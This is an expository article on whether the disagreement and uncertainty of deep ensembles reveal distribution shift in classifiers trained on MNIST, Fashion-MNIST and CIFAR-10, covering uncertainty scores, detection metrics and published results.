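# Ensemble uncertainty and distribution shift on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10

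## Distribution shift, deep ensembles and the three image datasets

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes and gives each class a probability. Engineers train it on labelled examples, then usually measure its accuracy on further examples from the same source. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives later. When the data shifts, accuracy on the old data may be a poor guide to accuracy on the new. One proposed safeguard is to train several networks on the same images and treat disagreement between them as a sign of shift. Much of the evidence for and against this idea comes from three datasets of very small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles).

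In a typical experiment from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s, on MNIST. They rotated the test digits by larger and larger angles, or slid them sideways, and recorded how the predictions changed. Then they tested the network on NotMNIST, which contains pictures of letters in the same format. A letter has no correct label among the ten digits, so the most useful prediction spreads probability evenly over all ten. The usual measure of that spread is entropy, which is zero when one class gets all the probability and highest when every class gets an equal share.

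Accuracy fell as the shift grew for every uncertainty method compared, including an ensemble of ten networks. When given images of letters, most of the methods labelled them as digits with high confidence (very low predictive entropy), so a user would have had no warning that the predictions were wrong.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) had earlier reported a more encouraging result in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained a different network on the same digits and found that entropy on NotMNIST letters rose as they added networks to the ensemble. The two findings are compatible, because entropy can rise and still be too low on too many images for anyone to act on it.

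### Kinds of distribution shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, p(x), differs between training and use, while the rule linking an image x to its label y, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, rotating a handwritten 3 changes the image but not its label. The change can be subtler than rotation. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) gives the examples of handwriting that slants to the right and animal photographs in which one breed or background predominates.

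Label shift changes the proportions of the classes, p(y), but not how the images in each class look. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) created it in *Failing Loudly* by deleting some of the class 0 images (the zeros in MNIST) from the test set. The remaining images are unchanged, so the shift can't be detected from any single image, and even a test on many images together needs a large sample. Across MNIST and CIFAR-10, their best-performing method detected the shift 7% of the time from a sample of 100 and 70% of the time from a sample of 10,000.

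The remaining kind of shift is the arrival of new classes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a fox. A fox shares many visual features with a dog, but neither label is right. Researchers call such a picture an out-of-distribution (OOD) input because it comes from a source other than the training distribution. They often grade OOD inputs by distance. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses "near-OOD" for classes that resemble the training classes in meaning and "far-OOD" for classes that do not. Near-OOD classes are generally harder to detect. For a cat-and-dog classifier, a fox is near-OOD and a handwritten 7 is far-OOD.

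The kind of shift determines what an experimenter can measure. A rotated digit keeps its true label, so the experimenter can measure the classifier's accuracy and calibration. If an image belongs to a new class, none of the labels the classifier can choose is correct, so the experimenter can only examine its uncertainty.

Authors disagree on what to call the different types of distribution shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for new classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates "label shift" with a newly added class, whereas *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reserves that term for changed class proportions. Tamang and colleagues treat new classes as a form of "concept shift", a term that elsewhere means a change in the relation between images and labels. Because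 the terms vary, an experiment's description of what was done to the images is a better guide to the type of shift than the name it uses.

### What a deep ensemble is

A deep ensemble is a set of networks, called members, that differ mainly in their random starting weights. In the version Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed, each member trains on the full training set in its own random order, and the ensemble's prediction is the unweighted average of the members' probabilities. They recommended five members as a default.

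Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs fit the labels of the training images. Very many settings of the weights achieve that, and training does little to constrain their outputs on inputs unlike any training image. On those inputs, a network's output depends heavily on its initial weights, so the members of an ensemble can agree almost perfectly on the training data and disagree elsewhere. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues illustrated this with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, where combining five networks improved the uncertainty estimates most in the regions far from the points.

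However, ensemble members are not guaranteed to diverge. The same researchers found that, among the NotMNIST letters, the members agreed most on I, which looks like a handwritten 1. All the members had learned to classify a single upright stroke the same way, and they still did so when the stroke was a letter.

Disagreement between members is also only one source of uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble gives a scrawled digit a 50% chance of being a 4 and a 50% chance of being a 9. Every member might give those same odds because the digit could be either. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data and which more training examples would not remove. Alternatively, half the members might put nearly all the probability on 4 and the other half on 9. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge and which more data can reduce. The averaged prediction is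 the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires looking at the individual members' outputs.

The epistemic part of the uncertainty seems the natural one to watch for detecting shift, since the training data contains no examples of a new class. But some shifts affect both the epistemic and the aleatoric parts. Heavy blur moves an image away from the training data and also removes the detail that distinguishes a 4 from a 9, so a rise in total uncertainty does not by itself show that the ensemble members disagree.

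### The three datasets

| Dataset | Content | Image format | Training images | Test images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28, greyscale | 60,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing, shoes and bags | 28 × 28, greyscale | 60,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

MNIST was created to remove a distribution shift. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced its digits to a collection from NIST, the US standards institute. In that collection, 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and 500 high school students wrote the test digits, which were substantially harder to read. To make the training and test sets resemble each other, MNIST's creators put half of the students in each and filled both up with employees' digits. They later cut the test set from 60,000 images to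 10,000.

Classifiers have long had near-perfect scores on MNIST. When Yadav and Bottou retrained a version of LeNet, it misclassified about 0.8% of the test digits. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) report in their paper *Fashion-MNIST* that the best published accuracies exceeded 99.7% by 2017.

The research arm of the online retailer Zalando built Fashion-MNIST as a replacement for MNIST. It consists of front-view product photographs that were shrunk, converted to greyscale and inverted, so that each product appears pale on a dark background, like an MNIST digit. Zalando's fashion experts supplied the labels: T-shirt/top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boot. The file format matches MNIST's, so a researcher only needs to change the download address to switch datasets. White products were left out because they showed up poorly against the photographs'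 light background. A white shirt would therefore be a small covariate shift for any classifier trained on the set.

In a blog post announcing Fashion-MNIST, Xiao (2017) gave three reasons for replacing MNIST: it is too easy, since a single pixel is enough to distinguish most pairs of digits pretty well; it is overused; and it cannot represent modern computer vision tasks. In *Fashion MNIST Year In Review*, Xiao (2018) recalled that the idea came from boredom, after a test of a new image-generating network on MNIST proved too trivial to be interesting.

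Fashion-MNIST is somewhat harder than MNIST. In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, a support vector machine, a standard method from before deep learning, scored 97.3% on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST. Deep networks have since closed much of that gap. *Residual Feature-Reutilization Inception Network for Image Classification* (2024) lists three well-known designs at 95.7% to 95.9% on Fashion-MNIST, and its own best at 96.2%.

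CIFAR-10 is the only one of the three datasets with colour and natural backgrounds. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton assembled it from a far larger collection of tiny web images. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *CIFAR-10* entry records that the larger collection was later retracted over sensitive content. The classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* notes that pickup trucks belong to neither "automobile" nor "truck", so a pickup can serve as an example of a new class close to the existing ones. Early networks misclassified 18% of the test images, or 11% when altered copies of the training images were added to the training set. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), small networks first trained on the much larger ImageNet collection reached 97.7% accuracy.

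The three datasets remain in use in good part because models train on them quickly. An ensemble's total training time grows in proportion to its number of members, and a careful study repeats the training several times. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) presents a training method that achieves the result in its title and another that reaches 96% in 46.3 seconds. With the faster method, five members take under 17 seconds of computing.

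The datasets are also useful because they are familiar and their images are easy to alter. Tutorials for *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library for uncertainty estimation, use MNIST to compare kinds of ensemble. A few lines of code can rotate a digit or add noise to a photograph, and the experimenter knows the exact type and strength of the change. CIFAR-10-C, a standard corrupted version of CIFAR-10, has 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) still uses it to test uncertainty estimates.

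*Tensor-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) describes MNIST as "a basic sanity check" and reports that researchers increasingly use Fashion-MNIST for meaningful assessment.

### Four meanings of "reveals shift"

The claim that an ensemble's uncertainty reveals distribution shift can mean at least four things, and each calls for a different measurement.

The weakest claim is that average uncertainty rises under shift. The experimenter tests this by comparing the mean uncertainty score on normal test images with the mean on shifted ones.

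A stronger claim is that the score separates individual shifted images from normal ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen shifted image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A system needs this separation to pass doubtful images to a person and handle the rest alone.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. For a classifier to stay calibrated when shift lowers its accuracy, its confidence must fall by the same amount. Ovadia and colleagues describe this as the ideal, because users could then take the growing uncertainty into account. Calibration doesn't apply to inputs from new classes, because the classifier has no correct label for them.

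Finally, a two-sample test can detect a shift in a whole batch. It takes two sets of data and estimates how surprising their differences would be if both came from the same distribution. *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies such a test to Fashion-MNIST, using a non-ensemble uncertainty score. The paper adds random noise to the images, raises the noise's average value step by step, and compares the resulting scores with those from noise averaging zero. Over 100 repetitions at each step, the test rejected "no shift" more often as the average grew. Such a test applies only to the batch as a whole, and Rabanser and colleagues say their own batch method cannot decide whether any given image is in or out of distribution.

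Average uncertainty can rise sharply under distribution shift even when the uncertainty score identifies few of the shifted images. Suppose 1,000 normal images all score 0.1, while 900 of 1,000 shifted images also score 0.1 and the other 100 score 1.0. Average uncertainty nearly doubles, from 0.1 to 0.19, and any reasonable two-sample test on batches of that size will detect the difference. But the AUROC, counting ties as half, is only 0.55. A system that relied on the score would miss the 900 shifted images that score the same as normal ones. Whether the classifier is calibrated on those 900 depends on how many it classifies correctly.

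The opposite failure is to raise an alarm over a real but harmless shift, which happened with MNIST itself. Rabanser and colleagues ran their batch tests on the official training and test sets, expecting to find no shift, but the tests detected one. The sixes were largely responsible: those in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A direct comparison of the two groups of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. By the researchers' own check, the shift did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

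## Training the ensemble and computing its uncertainty

For each image, an ensemble produces a table of probabilities with one row per member and one column per class. Every uncertainty score is calculated from this table. Training determines how much the rows differ, but which of those differences affect the result depends on the score used.

### The training recipe

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues build an ensemble of N networks as follows:

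1. Choose a proper scoring rule as the loss, the quantity that training reduces.
2. Give each network its own random starting weights.
3. Train each network separately on the full training set, shuffled into its own random order.
4. Optionally, add copies of the training images with small changes designed to raise the loss (adversarial training).
5. For a new image, average the N sets of probabilities, with equal weight for each network.

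A loss is a proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for image classifiers, has this property. The cross-entropy loss on an image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. Suppose 70% of the digits with an ambiguous shape are 4s and the rest are 9s. A network that gives 4 a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61 on them. One that gives 4 a probability of 99% has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss on each 9 is so high. Training with such a loss therefore discourages overconfidence, though only on images like those in the training set.

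Adversarial training shifts each pixel by 1% of its range, in whichever direction raises the loss, and keeps the original label. This is meant to make predictions vary smoothly around each training image. Adversarial training improved results on MNIST at every ensemble size. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, but the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

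The default of five members is a compromise between accuracy and computation. In the same researchers' test on ImageNet, a single network misclassified 22.2% of the images, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1% and an ensemble of ten misclassified 18.7%. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still describe five as common practice.

Several designs save computation and memory by having ensemble members share weights, but sharing can remove the differences that make an ensemble useful. One such design, BatchEnsemble, gives all members one large set of weights and lets each member rescale it slightly. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared BatchEnsemble with a deep ensemble on CIFAR-10 and concluded that BatchEnsemble behaves more like one network than several.

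### Why each member trains on all the images

Bagging is an older way to make ensemble members differ. Each member trains on its own random sample, which is as large as the original training set but drawn with replacement, so some images appear several times and others never appear. With n images, the chance that a given image appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 63% when n is large. A member trained on a bagged sample of CIFAR-10 would see about 31,600 of the 50,000 training images.

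Bagging is useful for methods that would otherwise produce the same model every time, but neural networks already vary without it. Gillis and Trappenberg summarise evidence that networks with different starting weights end up in separate low-loss regions, with high-loss barriers between them. Bagging therefore adds little variety to an ensemble, and each member misses over a third of the distinct training images. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse.

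Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, had already measured how much accuracy bagging loses on CIFAR-10. A single network reached 77.1% accuracy. An ensemble of four networks with different starting weights reached 80.7%, four bagged networks with the same starting weights reached 78.4%, and four bagged networks with different starting weights reached 79.0%. When they repeated the experiment with 31,500 distinct images and no duplicates, accuracy fell by a similar amount, so most of the loss came from the missing images.

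Lee and colleagues also counted the images that at least one member classified correctly, which came to 89.9% with or without bagging. With bagging, however, the members' averaged prediction was correct less often. They suspect that the bagged members' confident mistakes outweighed the correct votes. If so, bagging would also harm uncertainty scores, but they measured only accuracy. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) also tested bagging and found that it made the ensembles worse in every experiment.

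When every member trains on the same images, their disagreement can't show how much the networks would have changed with a different sample of images. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, estimated this missing uncertainty. To avoid bagging's loss of data, they kept every image and varied its weight in the loss. For CIFAR-10, they trained ten networks on each of ten reweighted training sets. Disagreement within a group of ten comes from the randomness of training, while differences between the groups' average predictions come from the data.

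On CIFAR-10, the part of the epistemic uncertainty due to the data was about a fifth as large as the part due to training randomness. On the other three datasets it was 0.42 to 0.55 times as large. An ordinary deep ensemble reproduced the training-randomness part well, with values about 94% as large and a rank correlation of 0.9, so it captured most of the epistemic uncertainty that could be measured. But reweighting CIFAR-10 can only imitate other samples from the same source and can't add images of a new class, so the experiment doesn't show how much uncertainty an ensemble misses under that kind of shift.

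Varying the data also works less well than varying the starting weights. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* describes ensembles made from pairs of networks that began with identical weights and trained on separate halves of CIFAR-10. Each member was a blend of the two networks' trained weights. With the ResNet design, two members made the same wrong prediction 19.7% of the time, compared with 10.5% for networks that had different starting weights. Averaging the predictions gave 72.2% accuracy with the shared start and 78.2% with different starts. Blending may account for some of the similarity, since two blends of the same sets of weights will have much in common.

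### The uncertainty scores

Let pₘ(c) be the probability that member m gives to class c, and let p̄(c) be its average over the N members. The entropy of a set of class probabilities p is H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the classes and measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) log[p(c)/q(c)], measures how far p departs from q and is zero when they are identical.

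| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Lack of confidence | 1 − max p̄(c) |
| Total uncertainty | H(p̄) |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | (1/N) Σ H(pₘ), summed over members |
| Epistemic uncertainty (mutual information) | H(p̄) − (1/N) Σ H(pₘ) |
| Summed KL disagreement | Σ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄), summed over members |

**Maximum probability** is the easiest uncertainty measure to interpret. If the ensemble is calibrated, it is the chance that the chosen label is correct, so a user who needs a certain accuracy can set a threshold and refer everything below it to a person. However, the maximum does not depend on how the remaining probability is spread. For example, the predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.693 and 1.040 nats.

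**Total uncertainty** takes every class into account and rises when the image is ambiguous or the members disagree. This makes it useful as a general alarm but less useful for diagnosis, because it doesn't separate the two causes. If an engineer uses it to decide which images to label next, many of the selected images will be inherently unclear, and the network will learn little from their labels.

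**Aleatoric uncertainty** is the average entropy of the members' separate predictions. It can identify inherently ambiguous images, but the estimate will be too low if the members are overconfident, for example about an illegible digit.

**Mutual information** is total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty. If a randomly picked member makes the prediction, mutual information measures how much you would learn about the predicted class from finding out which member was picked. If all members give the same probabilities, you would learn nothing, so the score is zero. The measure is appealing because it excludes uncertainty that every member shares.

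**Summed KL disagreement** adds up the KL divergence of each member's prediction from the ensemble's average prediction. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used it to find the images on which their ensemble's members agreed least. It equals N times the mutual information, where N is the number of members, so the two scores rank images identically within one ensemble. The sum isn't comparable between ensembles of different sizes, because it grows with the number of members even if their typical disagreement stays the same.

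The split of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts depends on the model as well as the image. Gillis and Trappenberg call it "a modeling convention" because changing the type of network or the input features can move the same variability from one part to the other.

### An example with five members and three classes

| Members' predictions | Lack of confidence | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Summed KL |
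|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five: (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Three: (1, 0, 0); two: (0, 1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 | 3.365 |
| Three: (0.5, 0.2, 0.3); two: (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.62 | 1.093 | 1.030 | 0.064 | 0.319 |
| All five certain of the same wrong class | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, every member assigns a probability of 0.5 to class one and 0.5 to class two. The averaged prediction is also (0.5, 0.5, 0), with an entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats. All of this uncertainty is aleatoric because the members' predictions are identical.

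In the second row, each member is certain, but three predict the first class and two predict the second. The average prediction is (0.6, 0.4, 0), which has an entropy of 0.673 nats. Each member's own entropy is zero, so all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between members. Total uncertainty is only slightly lower than in the first row, although its source is entirely different.

The third row has the same three-to-two split over the most likely class, but every member's prediction is uncertain, and mutual information falls to less than a tenth of its value in the second row. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) objects to this behaviour, arguing that mutual information measures divergence between predictions rather than ignorance. Members that have learned very little may all spread their probability across the classes, and such predictions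 can't diverge much.

Every score in the last row is zero. The scores would also be zero if all five members were certain of the right class, so no formula applied to these probabilities could tell the two cases apart. The NotMNIST letter I comes close to this in practice, because the members agreed to treat it much like a handwritten 1.

Some newer scores compare members with one another instead of with their average. Gillis and Trappenberg describe one that averages the KL divergence over all pairs of members. It gives 0.132 nats in the third row, about twice the mutual information, so it responds more to differences between vague predictions. But it is infinite in the second row, because KL divergence has no upper limit when one member gives zero probability to a class and another doesn't. Replacing it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and bounded, gives 0.333 nats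 in that row. Both scores need a calculation for every pair of members, which is trivial for five networks and ten classes but takes a lot of computation for large ensembles with thousands of classes.

A single number also doesn't show which classes the members disagree about. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) approximates mutual information as a sum of contributions, one per class. Each contribution depends on the variance of the members' probabilities for that class, divided by their average. Dividing by the average gives more weight to classes with a low average probability, so the same variance counts 50 times as much at an average of 0.01 as at 0.5. This breakdown is useful when some mistakes are much worse than others, because an alarm can be set to respond only to disagreement about the critical classes.

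### What a small ensemble cannot express

Five networks are a small sample of those that training could have produced, and this limits the uncertainty scores the ensemble can give. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) worked out several of these limits in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*.

The mutual information between the ensemble member and the predicted class cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of members or of the number of classes, whichever is smaller. This is because mutual information is at most the entropy of either variable, and a variable with k possible values has entropy of at most log k. MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have ten classes, so a large ensemble could in principle reach log 10, or 2.303 nats. Five members can reach at most log 5, or 1.609 nats, when each is certain of a different class.

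They also proved which values are possible when aleatoric uncertainty is exactly zero. Every member must then be certain of one class, so only the division of votes matters. Five members can divide their votes among three classes in five ways:

| Division of votes | Epistemic uncertainty (nats) |
|---|---|
| 5–0–0 | 0 |
| 4–1–0 | 0.500 |
| 3–2–0 | 0.673 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.950 |
| 2–2–1 | 1.055 |

A fully confident ensemble of this size can't register a disagreement of, say, 0.2 nats. The score is either zero or at least 0.5.

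Intermediate values are possible only when at least one member spreads its probability over more than one class. Suppose four members assign probability 1 to class one and the fifth predicts (0.9, 0.1, 0). Total uncertainty is 0.098 nats, of which 0.065 is aleatoric and 0.033 epistemic. Most of the total therefore counts as ambiguity in the data, even though four of the five predictions have zero entropy.

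Christensen and colleagues conjecture that cases like this one mark the edge of what is attainable. In these cases, all members are certain except at most one, which divides its probability between two classes. They proved the conjecture for two classes. It remains unproven for three or more, but their simulations support it and trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 did not violate it.

In ensembles of this form, the one uncertain member supplies all the aleatoric uncertainty. Its entropy is at most log 2, so the average over N members is at most log(2)/N. This bound is proved for any number of classes. If the conjecture is right, the additional unattainable combinations all lie at or below that level, which is 0.139 nats for five members and 0.069 for ten. In that range, the two kinds of uncertainty aren't independent, and when both are very small, the aleatoric part must be larger. Christensen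 and colleagues connect this effect with the falling share of epistemic uncertainty in larger networks.

Small ensembles also underestimate disagreement on average. If the members are independent draws from all the networks that training could produce, their average prediction will tend to be closer to them than the average of the whole population would be. Mutual information measures the members' distance from their own average, so it comes out too low. Its expected value rises or stays the same as members are added. A study may therefore find more epistemic uncertainty with twenty members than with five only because the ensemble is larger.

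The jackknife is a partial remedy that needs no further training. It recalculates the score with each member left out in turn and uses the change to estimate the error. Christensen and colleagues found that it made average disagreement on MNIST and CIFAR-10 mostly independent of ensemble size, except when there were fewer members than classes and the logarithmic cap still applied. The correction can be inaccurate for a single image. In the three-to-two split above, it raises disagreement from 0.673 to 0.802 nats, which is more than is possible for an ensemble divided between two classes.

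### Choosing a score

Researchers disagree about which score is best for detecting shift. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, trained ensembles of ten networks and tested them on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image datasets. On average, total uncertainty separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than epistemic uncertainty did, contrary to what much of the literature assumes. An epistemic score came first for only one of the 16 pairs. They suggest that the familiar datasets may contain so little ambiguity that a high aleatoric score is itself a sign of an unusual image.

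Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, report that mutual information worked best for the same task. The two groups compared different sets of scores. Hofman and colleagues derived theirs from different losses, whereas Schweighofer and colleagues varied which network makes the prediction and what stands in for the unknown true probabilities. The best score in one set may not be the best in the other, so neither result establishes a general ranking.

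The strength of the shift also matters. On CIFAR-10-C, Schweighofer and colleagues found that epistemic scores detected corruption of intermediate severity better than total uncertainty did, but this advantage disappeared at the highest severity. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, a deep ensemble's average total uncertainty rose from 0.136 on normal CIFAR-10 images to 0.593 on the most severely corrupted ones, and its average disagreement, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, rose from 0.037 to 0.176. Both increased by a factor of between four and five, so, at least in the averages, disagreement added little information to total uncertainty.

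If the purpose is to catch wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar images, the choice of measure should depend on how the system makes its predictions and how serious its errors are. Schweighofer and colleagues found that when a single network makes the predictions, its divergence from the other members is the best measure for detecting its mistakes. When the ensemble's average makes the predictions, a version of total uncertainty works best. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) recommends deriving the score from the loss that matters in use. If all misclassifications are equally serious, the matching measure of total uncertainty is one minus the maximum probability.

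Disagreement can also be a poor guide to which images to label, although many researchers recommend it for this. Schweighofer and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled Fashion-MNIST images and repeatedly added the 15 with the highest uncertainty scores. Selecting by epistemic uncertainty produced less accurate classifiers than selecting by total uncertainty, and after about 1,500 images it did slightly worse than choosing at random. On MNIST, selecting by mutual information did as well as selecting by total uncertainty.

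All these scores are computed from the same stored probabilities, so comparing them requires no additional training. But anyone who tries a dozen scores on one shifted dataset and reports the best one will overstate how well it would detect a different shift.

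## Testing on images of unfamiliar classes

To test an uncertainty score on unfamiliar classes, an experimenter trains an ensemble on one dataset, then scores that dataset's test set and images of different classes from another source. For example, an ensemble trained on Fashion-MNIST scores 10,000 new clothing images and 10,000 handwritten digits. If the score works, the digits get higher uncertainty values than the clothes.

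The familiar and unfamiliar images must be processed in the same way. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) warns of two shortcuts that make the test artificially easy. One is to rescale the unfamiliar images differently from the familiar ones. The other is to let batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal values using an average and a spread, take those two numbers from the current batch instead of the training data. The network then processes a batch of digits differently from a batch of clothes, and real inputs rarely arrive sorted that way.

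Some pairs of datasets recur throughout the literature:

| Training dataset | Usual foreign images |
|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST (letters), Fashion-MNIST, K-MNIST (cursive Japanese characters) |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST, NotMNIST |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-100 (100 narrower classes of object), Intel Image (landscapes and streets) |

The alternative is to hold out classes from a single dataset, for example by training on eight CIFAR-10 classes and testing on the other two. The familiar and unfamiliar images then share a source, format and style, so a difference in scores is more likely to come from the objects in them. The result depends on which classes are held out. For example, trucks are hard to detect if automobiles remain in the training set, whereas no other class resembles frogs that closely.

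Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used this design on ImageNet, training on the dogs and testing on everything else. The uncertainty on the unfamiliar images improved as they added networks. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, held out classes by date, which imitates how new classes turn up in practice. They trained classifiers on short stretches of DNA from ten classes of bacteria known before 2011 and tested them on 60 classes discovered after 2016.

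### AUROC and the false-alarm rate

AUROC is the fraction of all pairs of one foreign and one normal image in which the foreign image has the higher score. Suppose five normal images score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70, and four foreign images score 0.15, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80. The foreign images score higher than 2, 4, 4 and 5 of the normal images, respectively. That is 15 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

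AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of foreign images detected against the share of normal images flagged by mistake, as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it equals the proportion of pairs of one foreign and one normal image in which the foreign image scores higher.

A working system needs a single threshold, and AUROC doesn't measure how well any particular threshold performs. It is often reported alongside the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of normal images that raise an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the foreign images. With only four foreign images, reaching 95% detection requires catching all four. The threshold must drop to 0.15, where three of the five normal images also raise an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is 60%.

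Two scores with the same AUROC can have very different false-alarm rates. In a test on 100 normal and 100 foreign images, one score might rank 90 foreign images above every normal image and the other ten below them all. Its AUROC is 0.90, but catching 95 foreign images means flagging every normal one, a false-alarm rate of 100%. A second score might rank ten normal images above every foreign image and the other 90 below them all. Its AUROC is also 0.90, but its false-alarm rate when catching 95 foreign images is 10%.

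Neither measure accounts for how rare foreign images are. If 100 images in 100,000 are foreign, a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate at 95% detection raises 95 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Some researchers therefore also report AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of foreign images caught. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, tested a five-member CIFAR-10 ensemble on 10,000 SVHN images and 3,000 Intel Image photographs. The AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.938 for SVHN and 0.943 for Intel Image, but the AUPRCs were 0.919 and 0.794. The smaller number of Intel photographs probably explains much of this gap, because with fewer foreign images, the same number of false alarms makes up a larger share of all alarms.

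### Digits and letters

In the best-known test of this kind, models trained on MNIST digits are tested on NotMNIST letters. Two sets of results seem to conflict. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that entropy on the letters rose with ensemble size, while Ovadia and colleagues found that most methods were highly confident on them.

The earlier experiment used fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 200 units each. The main comparison was with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with randomly selected units switched off. Both methods gave familiar digits low entropy. On letters, entropy rose much faster as networks were added to the ensemble than as dropout runs were added, and dropout still gave some letters an entropy near zero. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. The ensemble's members agreed closely on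 the letter I and also on some versions of J.

The same researchers also mixed digits with letters and counted every prediction on a letter as an error. They then measured accuracy among the predictions above a chosen confidence. Dropout's accuracy stayed low even at high confidence, while the ensemble's was much higher. This test is closer to practical use than a comparison of entropies, because a user would act on the confident predictions and refer the rest to a person.

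Ovadia and colleagues used a convolutional network instead, but they reported similar trends under shift with a fully connected one, so network type is unlikely to explain the whole difference. They also tuned each method's training settings for good probabilities on held-out digits, which did not directly target predictions for letters.

The larger difference is that the earlier study compared the ensemble with a single network and with dropout, while the later one judged every method against an even spread of probability over the ten digits. Both studies presented the letter results as histograms rather than AUROCs, so they don't show how many letters a detector based on either ensemble would have caught.

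MNIST may also be a poor guide to which method works best. Among models trained on MNIST, stochastic variational inference gave the highest entropy on letters. This method learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. On CIFAR-10 and larger datasets, ensembles did best on most measures. Their entropy on SVHN images was also high, but temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained network's confidence using held-out images, gave the highest.

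### Ensemble results on other pairs

van Amersfoort and colleagues consider Fashion-MNIST against MNIST a much harder pair than MNIST against NotMNIST. The table gives AUROCs for single networks and for ensembles.

| Familiar → foreign | Source | Network | Single | Five members | Larger ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | Ren and colleagues | LeNet | 0.746 | 0.839 | 0.857 (20 members) |
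| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | van Amersfoort and colleagues | Three-layer convolutional | 0.843 | 0.861 | – |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | van Amersfoort and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 0.906 | 0.933 | 0.942 (15 members) |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | Manchingal | ResNet-50 | 0.931 | 0.938 | – |
| CIFAR-10 → Intel Image | Manchingal | ResNet-50 | 0.878 | 0.943 | – |
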